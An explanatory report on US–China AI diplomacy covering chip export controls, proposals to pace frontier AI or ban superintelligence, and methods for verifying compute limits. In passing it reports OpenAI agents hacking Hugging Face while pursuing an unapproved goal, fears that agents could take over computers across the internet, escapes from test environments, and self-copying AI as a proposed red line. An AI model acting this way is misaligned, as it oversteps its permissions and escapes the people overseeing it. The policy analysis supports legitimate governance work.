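Supporters of the controls argue that a lead gives American companies time to test dangerous models before a rival has anything similar. Amodei's case for pacing the frontier depends on such a lead. Bessent told CNBC that the lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

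Chinese companies' behaviour is good evidence that the controls hurt. They would have had little reason to train models in Malaysia if domestic chips had been plentiful and just as good, and Reuters reported that they were hurrying to reserve capacity abroad before the November rule. Even Chen, who opposes the controls, concedes that they raise China's training costs. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, could produce at most 200,000 that year. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its leading chip in 2026, roughly double its 2025 output. The two accounts differ on 2025, but all the figures are below the 750,000 H200s that Washington was prepared to license.

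Smuggling reduces the effect of export controls, but nobody knows well by how much. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. At the top of that range, smuggling would have rivalled Huawei's output. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, has claimed, though only in a social media post, that DeepSeek, Moonshot and others developed their latest models on banned Blackwell chips.

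Opponents reply that the controls speed up the Chinese chip industry they are meant to hold back. In May 2025 Jensen Huang called them a "failure" and said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from nearly 95% to 50% in about four years, according to Shine's *Nvidia CEO Huang says US AI chip export controls a 'failure'*. He said the controls had given Chinese chipmakers "the spirit, the energy and the government support" to catch up. Nvidia was losing billions of dollars in sales, so Huang had an interest in saying this, but the fall in market share fits his account. But China had been subsidising its chip industry since well before 2022, so the controls probably accelerated that policy rather than started it.

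The H200 is a test of what happens when Washington loosens export controls, and the result has been awkward for both camps. Huang had expected sales to keep China using American technology, but Beijing kept the chips out. Semafor's *China cools on Nvidia chips* (2025) reports that by December 2025 he was unsure China would accept them. Bessent took the "paucity of orders" as a sign that China was trying to build its own chips and was probably many years behind. But when customs officials block deliveries, low sales reflect government policy and are weak evidence of what companies want or how good the domestic alternatives are.

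Opponents also believe the controls convince Beijing that American talk of safety is a form of containment. Chinese officials at the 2024 Geneva talks behaved as if they thought so, and kept returning to chips. In May 2025, after Washington warned companies against using Huawei's AI chips, China said the warning had seriously undermined that month's trade agreement, according to TRT Global's *Kontrol ekspor AS atas chip AI ke China adalah 'kegagalan'*. The controls have soured the talks and taken up time in them, but the events of 2026 suggest they have not kept China away. Beijing condemned the November rule as contrary to what the two presidents had agreed, and two days later Xi called for more coordination with Trump on AI safety.

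A lead improves safety only if someone uses the time for testing, and the export controls do not require American companies to do so. In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, a narrow lead was the most dangerous kind. A lag of six to eight months may keep the leader from slowing down and push the follower to hurry.

### Chips as a bargaining item

Washington has already bargained with chip controls. Bessent said in July 2025 that the H20 had served as a "negotiating chip" in trade talks, and Lutnick linked the renewed sales to China's supply of rare earth magnets. After the Busan meeting that October, the United States suspended a rule that would have extended the Entity List to subsidiaries of listed companies, and China suspended its new controls on rare earths. The administration also refrained from blacklisting DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies to avoid raising tensions, according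 to a June 2026 Reuters report repeated in The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026).

Neither government is known to have offered to trade chips for AI safety commitments. The US trade representative said chip controls did not come up at the May 2026 summit. Trump suggested in November that China might be able to buy Blackwell chips in two or three years, when they are no longer the most advanced (Head Topics, *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*), but he asked for nothing in return.

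The United States has a practical reason to refuse such an exchange. Chips sold to China would keep working for years, but China could abandon a safety promise the next day, perhaps without anyone noticing. Officials who regard the US lead in AI as a safety measure would see the deal as giving up real protection for a promise that China might not keep. Many in Congress also want tighter controls, and a bill introduced in April 2026 would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment.

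Beijing objects to treating the removal of the controls as a concession. It describes them as an abuse that Washington should correct, and offering something in return for their removal would imply that they were legitimate. It has also seen how unreliable American licences can be, since Washington halted sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025 and allowed them again in July. If China rebuilt its industry around Nvidia's chips, it would be vulnerable to another reversal, and Huawei would have lost customers in the meantime.

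Offering rented computing power would suit the Americans better, because a data centre can cut off a customer within a day if China breaks its word. The November rule leaves room for such a deal, since BIS will consider licences for remote access case by case. But Beijing is building its own chips so that Washington cannot cut it off so easily.

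## 2025–2026: proposals for what the two states could agree

Researchers, campaigners and AI companies have suggested many things the two governments could agree on besides trading chips for safety commitments. The least demanding proposals would only change what officials talk about, while the most demanding is a treaty to stop both countries from building superintelligence.

### Common ground in policy documents

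In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) looked for subjects on which official talks could start from some agreement. In April 2024 they collected 44 documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, including regulations, technical standards, company white papers and papers announcing new models. They read the originals line by line and picked out 430 passages, which they sorted by the risk or type of rule discussed. Two of them independently judged how far the countries agreed on each subject and settled any differences by discussion.

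| Agreement | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong** | Too little information for users, unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety, consulting companies and experts |
| **Moderate** | Failure in unusual conditions, bias, unexplained decisions, dangerous capabilities, weak cybersecurity | Outside audits, licensing or registration, watermarks, model evaluations, adversarial testing |
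| **Weak** | Privacy | Risk assessments, disclosure, limits on data and compute, liability, pilot schemes |

The strong agreement is mostly about ordinary product quality. On the most serious dangers, the two countries use similar words for different things. In American documents, the concern is whether a model would make a chemical or biological weapon easier to build than the internet already does. A Chinese state think tank that tests models put hazardous chemicals under "content security", alongside gambling and pornography. Both countries also had some form of registration, but the American system covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, while the Chinese one covered services that could mobilise public opinion.

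Siddiqui and colleagues recommend official talks on testing models for national security risks and on keeping advanced models away from criminals and other non-state groups. Documents from both countries mention the theft of model weights. Washington would have to work with Beijing against theft while accusing Chinese companies of copying American models. Because anyone can download published weights without stealing them, Beijing would have to consider whether its companies should keep publishing their most capable models.

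The study may be out of date. The executive branch supplied 161 of the 189 American passages, many of them from a 2023 order by President Biden that Trump has since revoked. Siddiqui and colleagues argue that much of American policy has still continued from one president to the next, including an interest in technical standards and a limited willingness to negotiate with China. Trump's 2025 action plan supports their argument, since it kept tests for national security risks. They also concede that the subjects the countries agree on may not be the ones most worth discussing.

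They left out international declarations to study what each country tells its own people. Joint statements by scientists go much further. One from 2024, quoted in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024), warns of "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity within our lifetimes".

### Research that rivals can share

Besides holding talks, the two governments could let their scientists work together. Rivals have shared safety technology before. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic designs of its permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. The United States benefited from safer Soviet weapons, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing how American bombs worked.

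In *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) asked which AI research has the same advantages. They considered four dangers of joint work: it could make AI more capable everywhere, help the rival catch up, expose national secrets, or give the rival a chance to plant a hidden flaw.

They found verification research and shared protocols relatively safe. A method for confirming how much compute a developer used does not help anyone build a better model. However, a partner could hide a back door in the method and later use it to fake compliance, so they suggest developing such tools in public and paying outsiders to find flaws. Shared protocols, such as a common definition of an AI incident and rules on who should report what to whom, mostly record what both sides already know.

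Joint evaluation of models is riskier. To measure a model's dangerous capabilities, testers look for ways to get the best possible performance from it, and those techniques can also improve the model. For example, telling a model to "think step by step" greatly raised scores on many tasks, and developers later built the instruction into some of their models. Tests of hacking ability may also reveal weaknesses in a country's networks.

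This finding seems to conflict with the advice to hold official talks on dangerous capabilities, but the two governments could agree on which dangers to test for, and what result should raise an alarm, without exchanging tests. Each would then run its own. The weakness is that neither would know how thoroughly the other had tested.

American officials who distrust any technical cooperation with China can point out that even harmless projects build a rival's expertise. Bucknall and colleagues don't fully answer this objection because they did not weigh the benefits of cooperation against its risks. But much of the exchange already takes place. Chinese researchers have been the most frequent foreign co-authors of American AI safety researchers since 2017. Official cooperation would mainly require Washington to let government experts take part, and Beijing to include scientists with some authority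 in talks it has usually left to diplomats.

### Red lines

On 22 September 2025, campaigners launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines, urging governments to agree by the end of 2026 on what AI must never do or be used for. The campaigners also want an independent body to enforce the agreement. More than 200 politicians and scientists signed the call initially, including ten Nobel laureates, according to the encyclopaedia article *Global call for AI red lines*.

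The call suggests possible bans rather than setting a fixed list. They include bans on lethal autonomous weapons, on AI systems that copy themselves and on the use of AI in nuclear warfare. Some would bind users. For instance, a ban on letting AI launch a nuclear weapon would restrict how armed forces use any system they own. Others would bind developers, who would have to guarantee that a model never copies itself, even if a user asks it to. This is much harder because a test can show only that the model did not copy itself under the test conditions.

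How much each country would have to give up depends on which red lines the negotiators choose. Neither government has an obvious use for a system that copies itself beyond anyone's control, and in Lima both accepted human control of nuclear launches. A ban on autonomous weapons would deny both armies something they want. Other suggestions, such as bans on mass surveillance and social scoring, would conflict with Chinese domestic policy.

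Because the call did not list specific bans, people who disagreed about particular ones could still support the principle, though critics can fairly say that this avoids the difficult part. The two governments could begin by agreeing on a single ban. A global enforcement body is less likely. Two days after the call's launch, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected centralised international control of AI. Yet that same week Trump proposed using AI to verify the ban on biological weapons, so his administration did not oppose every international prohibition. Neither of the autumn summits of 2026 produced an agreed list.

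### Pacing the frontier

Pacing would affect all frontier development, not only the particular abilities or uses that red lines forbid. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as moderating when AI systems above a given capability level are developed in a particular place. A government could do this by requiring tests before each large step, without stopping work altogether.

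The idea gained support inside the industry in July 2026, days after OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. In an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", employees of the leading developers asked the US government to support an international effort to build "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier". They did not ask for an immediate slowdown. Fortune (2026) reported that the signatories included Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

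The blogger thezvi reports 1,224 signatures in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, and cites a count of 546 from Anthropic, 350 from OpenAI and 199 from Google. These signatories were only about 4% of the three workforces, but they included many of the companies' most senior researchers. Both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter. Meta was divided. On the day its chief scientist signed, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, complained that rival labs' discourse was "overwhelmingly filled with doom", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*.

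Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) criticised the letter for being too mild. He argued that a phrase like "emerging risks" could mean either today's escapes from test environments or the replacement of humanity by machines. Thezvi agreed that the wording was ambiguous but considered this necessary to get so many signatures. The mild wording may also help diplomacy, since a government can prepare the means to slow down without admitting that it needs them yet.

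Amodei went further in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he gave two reasons for slowing down. AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors, and the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a group of agents might do when it pursued a goal nobody had approved. He feared that in six to 12 months a more capable group could take over computers across the internet. He thought even "an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability would greatly reduce the danger if companies spent the time on safety.

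He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as its employees, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Some bank supervisors work inside banks in this way. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress. They would need their governments' help, partly because competition law restricts what rivals may agree among themselves.
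3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei also wants to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China and to stop Chinese companies from stealing or distilling American models, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Under his plan, American companies would therefore slow down within the limits of their lead, while China would have to accept restraint when it is behind, with no relief from the controls that help keep it there.

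Neither government welcomed the idea. Four days before the essay appeared, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause", according to the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank. Trump also opposed a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", according to *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026). The Chinese state newspaper Global Times called Amodei's plan an attempt to "exclude China from the global AI governance system" (quoted in Alberto, *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*).

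A deal may still be possible despite these responses. Bessent's objection is a prediction about China, which Washington could test by making an offer. The Chinese newspaper objected to a plan that would preserve the American lead, and might object less to limits that applied equally to both countries. The Center for American Progress suggested some modest ways to begin, including a working group with a fixed date for its first meeting. The two governments would also define a "genuine security threat" that would oblige them to slow down later. They could agree on that definition without first agreeing on how dangerous AI is today.

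Amodei's language may make an offer harder for China to accept. In *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, a reader's letter to a Singapore newspaper, Falcucci argues that China is unlikely to negotiate after being called "authoritarian" and a "grave danger". He would start from dangers that both countries recognise, as the superpowers did in the SALT talks. Moscow and Washington negotiated in those years despite hostile language, so the wording is probably a smaller obstacle than the chip controls. The wording may also be why some people in Washington would accept the proposal.

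Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to the messenger for a different reason. Karpf doubts that Anthropic, which was leading the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public, should help decide how fast everyone moves. Amodei's second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, partly answers him. In it, Amodei asks for legislation that would require risk assessments, outside audits and embedded evaluators, and would set speed limits on AI that improves itself. Congress would then make the rules, although Anthropic would still have had a large part in designing them.

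In that essay Amodei calls stopping AI development "infeasible and undesirable". He thinks the right choices can make the risks very small. Thezvi replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it. Their disagreement affects what the two countries would need to agree on. If careful engineering is enough, they need only agree to take their time, but if nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, they would have to agree not to build one.

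### A treaty to halt superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group, published a letter calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. More than 50,000 people had signed it when the Center for AI Safety described it in its newsletter. A month later, researchers at MIRI turned the idea into a draft agreement.

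*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Members would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor runs above 10²². Training Kimi K2 Thinking took about four times the 10²⁴ limit, and training Grok 3 took about 350 times. People could still use today's safe models.

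The draft would also require owners to move any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips into a monitored data centre. At 40% of their top speed, 16 H100s would take about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations and 18 days to reach 10²². A small group with unregistered chips could therefore still train modest models in secret, but could not approach the ban's threshold soon enough to be useful unless its methods improved.

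Better methods would let developers build stronger models with the same compute, so the draft also prohibits research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. This is probably its most intrusive part, because researchers can test many ideas on a few chips and much of this work also improves ordinary products. Members could respond to violations, including those by countries outside the coalition, with measures ranging from economic pressure to sabotage and, as a last resort, force. The threat resembles the deterrence by sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues proposed, but here it would support a rule that states had agreed on.

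Washington would give up its lead in the technology on which its largest companies are staking their future. Beijing would lose its chance to catch up and would have to admit monitors to its data centres. Amodei objects to stopping because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. The MIRI draft tries to meet this objection by binding China as well as the United States, but how well it does so depends on verification. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist. They offer the draft as a direction for research and policy. That may be its main use for now, since governments that wanted a halt after a serious accident would have little time to write an agreement from scratch.

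### One issue or a package

The two countries must decide whether to negotiate each AI issue separately or as part of a package. A package, such as chips in return for safety promises, can give each side something it wants. But each added subject gives both governments another reason to refuse. At Reykjavik in 1986, the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev tied an agreement on medium-range missiles to limits on American missile defence, and the meeting failed. He dropped the condition in February 1987, and he and President Reagan signed the INF Treaty that December.

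Separating AI safety from chips would suit Washington because it could keep its export controls, but Beijing may see this as a concession for the same reason. The approach is most promising where China benefits from the safety measure itself, such as a warning about escaped agents or keeping dangerous models away from criminals. AI Frontiers' *America First Meets Safety First* argues that Trump's taste for bilateral deals could allow limited cooperation of this kind while the two countries continue to compete.

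### Steps without a signature

Governments can also act first and invite the other side to follow. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons from abroad and from its ships. Gorbachev announced similar cuts eight days later. The two countries removed thousands of weapons without a treaty, but they had no inspections, and Washington later complained that Russia had not done everything it promised.

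AI companies have already tried reciprocal steps on a small scale. OpenAI promised to accept embedded evaluators soon after Anthropic did. The US government could similarly announce that American developers would test their most capable models for certain dangers before release, and invite China to require the same of its developers before they publish any weights. The United States would lose little if China did not respond, but it could lose its lead if it slowed development and China did not. Reciprocal steps therefore suit testing and disclosure better than limits on development.

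### Two countries or many

Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI and signed the employees' letter, thinks the United States and China are enough to start with and that other countries would follow. The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) estimates that the two hold about 90% of the world's AI computing capacity, with 75% in the United States and 15% in China. Two countries can also agree on a text faster than the United Nations' 190-plus members.

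But China prefers the UN, and other countries may resent rules they had no part in writing. The nuclear powers faced a similar problem in the 1960s. In August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty to a disarmament conference in Geneva. Other governments won changes, and the treaty opened for signature in July 1968. A US–China text on AI could follow the same route. It would eventually need more members, because a developer who faced strict limits in both countries could move to a third.

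The same Korea Times article recommends starting with voluntary pledges between companies, then moving to binding rules and an international enforcement body. This order lets governments learn which checks work before they commit themselves, but it also gives the companies time to shape the rules or lose interest in them.

### An executive understanding or a treaty

The US president can agree to an incident channel or a joint research programme on his own authority, as Kennedy did with the hotline. Such an agreement can take effect within days, but another president can drop it just as quickly. In 2018 Trump withdrew from the Iran nuclear agreement, which the Obama administration had concluded in 2015 without submitting it to the Senate as a treaty.

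A limit on AI development would be harder to handle through an understanding between the president and Xi. A 1961 law forbids the government to commit to limiting American armed forces or armaments "in a militarily significant manner" except through a treaty or an act of Congress. Nobody has settled whether a cap on training commercial models would count as such a limit. Even if it did not, the president would need legal authority to make private companies obey the cap, and an understanding with Xi would not provide it.

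Approval by two thirds of the Senate would make a commitment more durable, but the president would need votes from both parties to get it. Senators can also withhold approval to punish the other country for something unrelated. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, President Jimmy Carter asked the Senate to delay its vote on the SALT II treaty. The Senate never voted on it, although both countries largely observed the treaty's limits for several years.

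As a middle course, Congress could pass an act that approves an agreement with China and gives an agency power over American developers. An act needs only ordinary majorities in both chambers, which is how Congress authorised the SALT I freeze on launchers in 1972, while the Senate approved the treaty on missile defences. In China, the standing committee of the legislature ratifies treaties, and it is very unlikely to reject one that Xi has signed. Beijing therefore has reason to worry about whether Washington can carry out what it agrees to, while Washington worries more about whether it could detect a Chinese breach.

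### Public support

Americans appear more cautious than their government. The Future of Life Institute surveyed 2,000 American adults in the autumn of 2025 and reported that 64% thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. Only 5% favoured fast development without regulation. The institute campaigns for a ban, and its 64% combines people who would accept superhuman AI later with people who never would.

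In a Gallup survey of 3,128 American adults in spring 2025, 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% preferred the fastest possible development with fewer rules. These results don't show what Americans would choose if they expected China to continue developing AI without slowing down.

There is much less evidence from China. In a 2024 Ipsos survey of 32 countries, 83% of respondents in China agreed that products and services that use AI have more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% in the United States. Ipsos warns that its online sample in China is more urban, educated and affluent than the population. People can also like AI products and still want strict rules for them. In April 2023, a Beijing research centre polled several hundred people online. More than 90% supported safety and governance rules for large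 models, but far fewer supported a proposed six-month pause in training the largest ones. The poll took place before most of China's leading models existed, and respondents may have been reluctant to oppose an industry that the state promotes.

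## 2023–2026: how each side could check the other's compliance

Even with public support, a limit on AI would not last long unless each government could check that the other was complying. Researchers have been designing such checks since 2023. Most of their methods involve tracking the hardware, because training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips and as much electricity as a town.

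### Why a large training run is hard to hide

Only a few companies can make the chips. TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors and dominates the packaging that joins them to their memory. Three firms make that memory, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) argue in *How to Catch a GPU* that this concentration would let inspectors follow each new chip from the factory to a data centre. An agreement with China would also need inspectors at the factories that make Huawei's chips.

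How easily anyone could check a compute limit depends on how many chips it takes to reach it. In training, an H100 performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, so in 100 days it performs

4 × 10¹⁴ × 86,400 × 100 ≈ 3.5 × 10²¹ operations

A run of 10²⁶ operations in 100 days therefore needs about 29,000 H100s. Koopmanschap and Barten use a figure of roughly 10 megawatts (MW) for every 10,000 chips. At that rate, the run would draw about 29 MW, more than 20,000 average American homes use. MIRI's draft treaty would leave clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored. A cluster of 16 could reach 10²⁴ operations in about five years but would need about 500 years to reach 10²⁶.

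| Limit (operations) | Where it appears | H100s needed for 100 days | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | MIRI's draft treaty | 290 | 0.3 MW |
| 10²⁵ | The EU's AI Act | 2,900 | 3 MW |
| 10²⁶ | California's transparency act | 29,000 | 29 MW |
| 10²⁷ | The highest of the proposed bans that Koopmanschap and Barten list | 290,000 | 290 MW |

The strictest limits are the hardest to check because they cover even small clusters of chips, which are easier to hide than large data centres. Nobody could hide a 290 MW data centre for long, but 290 chips fit in three shipping containers.

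### A design based on nuclear inspections

The first detailed plan came from Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Chinchilla is a language model from the British company DeepMind). Shavit took nuclear inspections as his example, since the same centrifuges can enrich uranium for power stations or for bombs. His system would work as follows:

1. Governments register every AI chip as it leaves the factory and record who owns it.
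2. At random moments, the chip's built-in software (its firmware) copies the part of the model's weights then in memory. It stores a hash of the copy, a short fingerprint that would change if anyone altered the copy. The operator keeps the copy itself.
3. The developer keeps a transcript of the training, including the data, the settings and earlier versions of the weights.
4. Inspectors choose chips at random, check their serial numbers, look for tampering and collect the hashes.
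5. For each hash, the developer must produce the matching transcript. The two sides test together whether that training would really have led to those weights.

Inspectors would learn how much compute the developer used and what kind of data it trained on, but Shavit wants the testing done without ever showing them the weights or the data itself. He thinks it would be very hard to invent a false transcript that leads to exactly the same weights.

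Inspectors don't have to look at every chip. If a share *x* of the registered chips took part in a forbidden run, the chance that *n* randomly chosen chips all missed it is (1 − *x*)ⁿ. To catch the run with probability *p*, inspectors must examine

*n* ≥ log(1 − *p*) / log(1 − *x*)

chips. Suppose that 29,000 of a million registered chips took part and that each stored at least one hash. Then *x* is 2.9%, and 79 chips are enough for a 90% chance of catching the run. Shavit's own formula also allows for chips that happen to have stored nothing useful. He estimated that about 232 inspectors could detect a run of 10²⁵ operations anywhere among ten million chips, when the International Atomic Energy Agency had 280. The world now has about 20 million frontier AI chips, according to Epoch AI's count, so at the chip speeds he assumed the inspectorate would have to be twice as large.

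### How better methods erode a fixed limit

A compute limit is a proxy for a limit on ability, and it becomes a weaker one as developers learn to train more efficiently. Suppose training a model with some dangerous ability takes 10²⁶ operations today, and each year the compute required falls to either a third or a sixth of the previous year's. The table shows how many H100s a developer would need for a 100-day run, and how many of a million registered chips inspectors would have to examine for a 90% chance of detecting the run.

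| Years from now | Chips needed, threefold gain | Chips to inspect | Chips needed, sixfold gain | Chips to inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29,000 | 79 | 29,000 | 79 |
| 1 | 9,600 | 238 | 4,800 | 477 |
| 2 | 3,200 | 716 | 800 | 2,900 |
| 3 | 1,100 | 2,100 | 130 | 17,000 |

If the limit stayed at 10²⁶, a developer could legally train the model as soon as methods improved at all. To prevent this, negotiators would have to lower the limit as fast as methods improved. With a threefold gain each year, it would fall to 10²⁴, the strictest level in the earlier table, after a little over four years; with a sixfold gain, after about two and a half. Faster chips add to the problem, since a Blackwell B200 does the work of more than two H100s.

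Shavit replies that society most needs time to adapt to the newest abilities, and that the runs that produce them will probably stay large enough to detect. This is a good argument for a rule meant to slow the frontier, but a weaker one for a rule meant to keep a particular ability, such as help with biological weapons, away from everyone, because that ability stays dangerous long after the frontier has moved on. An agreement of this kind would need a date for reviewing the limit, or restrictions, like those in MIRI's draft, on research into better methods.

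### Checks that could begin within a year

Shavit concentrated on hardware, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) also includes methods that rely on people. Its six layers of verification are security features in the chips, taps on the network, physical sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Each would provide largely independent evidence, so a country would have to defeat all six to cheat undetected. Baker and colleagues expect the hardware layers to remain open to evasion until engineers have made substantial progress, while the layers that rely on people need relatively little preparation.

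Some ways of locating chips are also close to ready. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) looks for methods that the United States could introduce in about a year to enforce its export controls, and that might later serve an agreement. Each government could use a register of chips to see how many the other's companies own and where those companies say they keep them. Many chips would be missing from the register at first. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's chips to an owner. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could account for much of the rest, but around a million might remain untraced, enough for more than 30 simultaneous runs of 10²⁶ operations. An agreement would therefore have to begin with each side declaring its existing chips, and either side could falsify its declaration.

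A location check can show whether a registered chip is where its owner claims. A trusted server sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the server measures the delay. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, and the owner can delay a reply but cannot make it travel faster than that. If a server in Kuala Lumpur gets an answer within five milliseconds, the chip must be less than 500 kilometres away. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,500 kilometres away, would need at least 25 milliseconds to answer.

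The method reveals only a chip's rough position. It fails if someone extracts the chip's key and answers from another machine, and it does not work while the chip is in a warehouse. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) rated its feasibility high but put it two to four years away. Avellar and Grunewald are more optimistic because the method can use security features that chips already have.

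Inspectors can already visit data centres to count chips and read serial numbers, but a visit does not show what the chips were doing the day before. It also reveals a good deal about the building, its equipment and perhaps its customers, which is why Avellar and Grunewald rate visits as both highly effective and invasive. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that inspections take a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring.

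Inspectors can be deceived even when they visit in person. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. They allege that inspectors saw dummy servers with false labels and serial numbers in place of machines already shipped to China, and that one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm. Inspectors therefore need to switch the equipment on and test it. Video tours are cheaper but easier to fake, especially now that AI can generate the footage. Avellar and Grunewald suggest also having inspectors name a chip that its owner must send back at short notice.

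Satellites can observe a country without its permission. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) puts methods that don't need permission in a separate category. Satellite images reveal little about what happens inside a building, but they show how it gets rid of heat. A site with 10,000 H100s needs cooling towers or large chillers, which look out of place on a small building, while the cooling equipment for 1,000 chips looks like a hospital's. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an automatic image classifier that recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all the smaller ones.

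Electricity records can help identify data centres, but only if the local utility shares them, and a constant 10 MW load could also come from a bitcoin mine or a factory. An earlier study estimated that there were between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, which is probably an undercount. Inspectors could visit that many sites, but not the 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. These estimates assume that nobody is hiding data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out that a government could conceal a cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s by disguising the site.

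A secret run on that scale needs many engineers, electricians and managers, any of whom might report it. If 200 people knew about a violation and each had an independent 1% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. But a government would choose loyal people for such a project and tell most of them very little. An engineer who told the other country's officials would also risk prosecution for espionage. An agreement could reduce that risk by creating a joint office where staff could report violations, and only violations, without punishment. Each government would still have to trust the other not to retaliate quietly. Baker and colleagues consider such reporting programmes among the options closest to ready, but they cannot say how well these would work against a determined state.

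### Checks on what the chips are doing

Counting chips does not show whether a data centre is serving customers or training a forbidden model. Methods that could show this must also protect secrets, and most are still being designed or tested in laboratories. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative says an ideal scheme would prove compliance while keeping both sides' most important secrets safe. In the initiative's report, *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) explored how states might verify five families of agreements. Harack, the report's lead author, argues in *AI Verification* (2026) that new tools could make AI rules credible without exposing secrets.

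**Records on the chip.** Shavit's snapshots would give the most direct evidence of training. They would reveal only hashes until the developer hands over a transcript. The method depends on firmware that the operator cannot replace. Scher and Thiergart think the H100's protection against reinstalling old firmware is probably too weak, so the method may need new chips. The firmware also cannot easily distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling. Shavit would exempt some chips until someone solves this problem, but a developer who wanted to cheat would use the exempt chips.

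Each government would also have to trust the other country's chipmakers, since Washington would rely on records from Huawei chips and Beijing on records from Nvidia chips. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors in its H20 chip. Nvidia denied building any in. Independent experts could examine chip designs, but Baker and colleagues list checking that a finished chip matches its design as a problem still to be solved.

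An operator could declare all its computing work, and inspectors could pick a few jobs and run them again. They would do this in a small data centre that both sides guard, so that they learned only whether the results matched. A mismatch would suggest a false declaration, but rerunning an honestly declared job may not give exactly the same result, as Badash, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) explain in *Hawkeye*.

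The same AI computation can give slightly different results on different chips or software because they add millions of numbers in different orders and round along the way. For example, if a machine that keeps only whole numbers adds 0.4 to 1,000 and then adds another 0.4, it rounds down each time and gets 1,000. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, which rounds to 1, and the total is 1,001. A cheat could blame rounding for a discrepancy, or hide information in it. *DiFR* (2025) proposes a statistical test of whether the differences are small enough to be explained by rounding.

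Cankaya (2026) found in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* that inspectors may not need to accept any difference between the original outputs and their own. When Cankaya ran language models repeatedly on rented Nvidia chips, keeping the hardware, software and number of requests processed together the same, the outputs matched to the last bit, except with a few programs that add numbers in an unpredictable order. Cankaya also wrote a program for ordinary processors that reproduced the rounding of four types of Nvidia chip, so inspectors would not always need the same hardware. Operators would need to record only one extra number for each step. But Cankaya tested models answering requests, not training. A training run also uses far more chips and takes months, so inspectors could repeat only parts of it.

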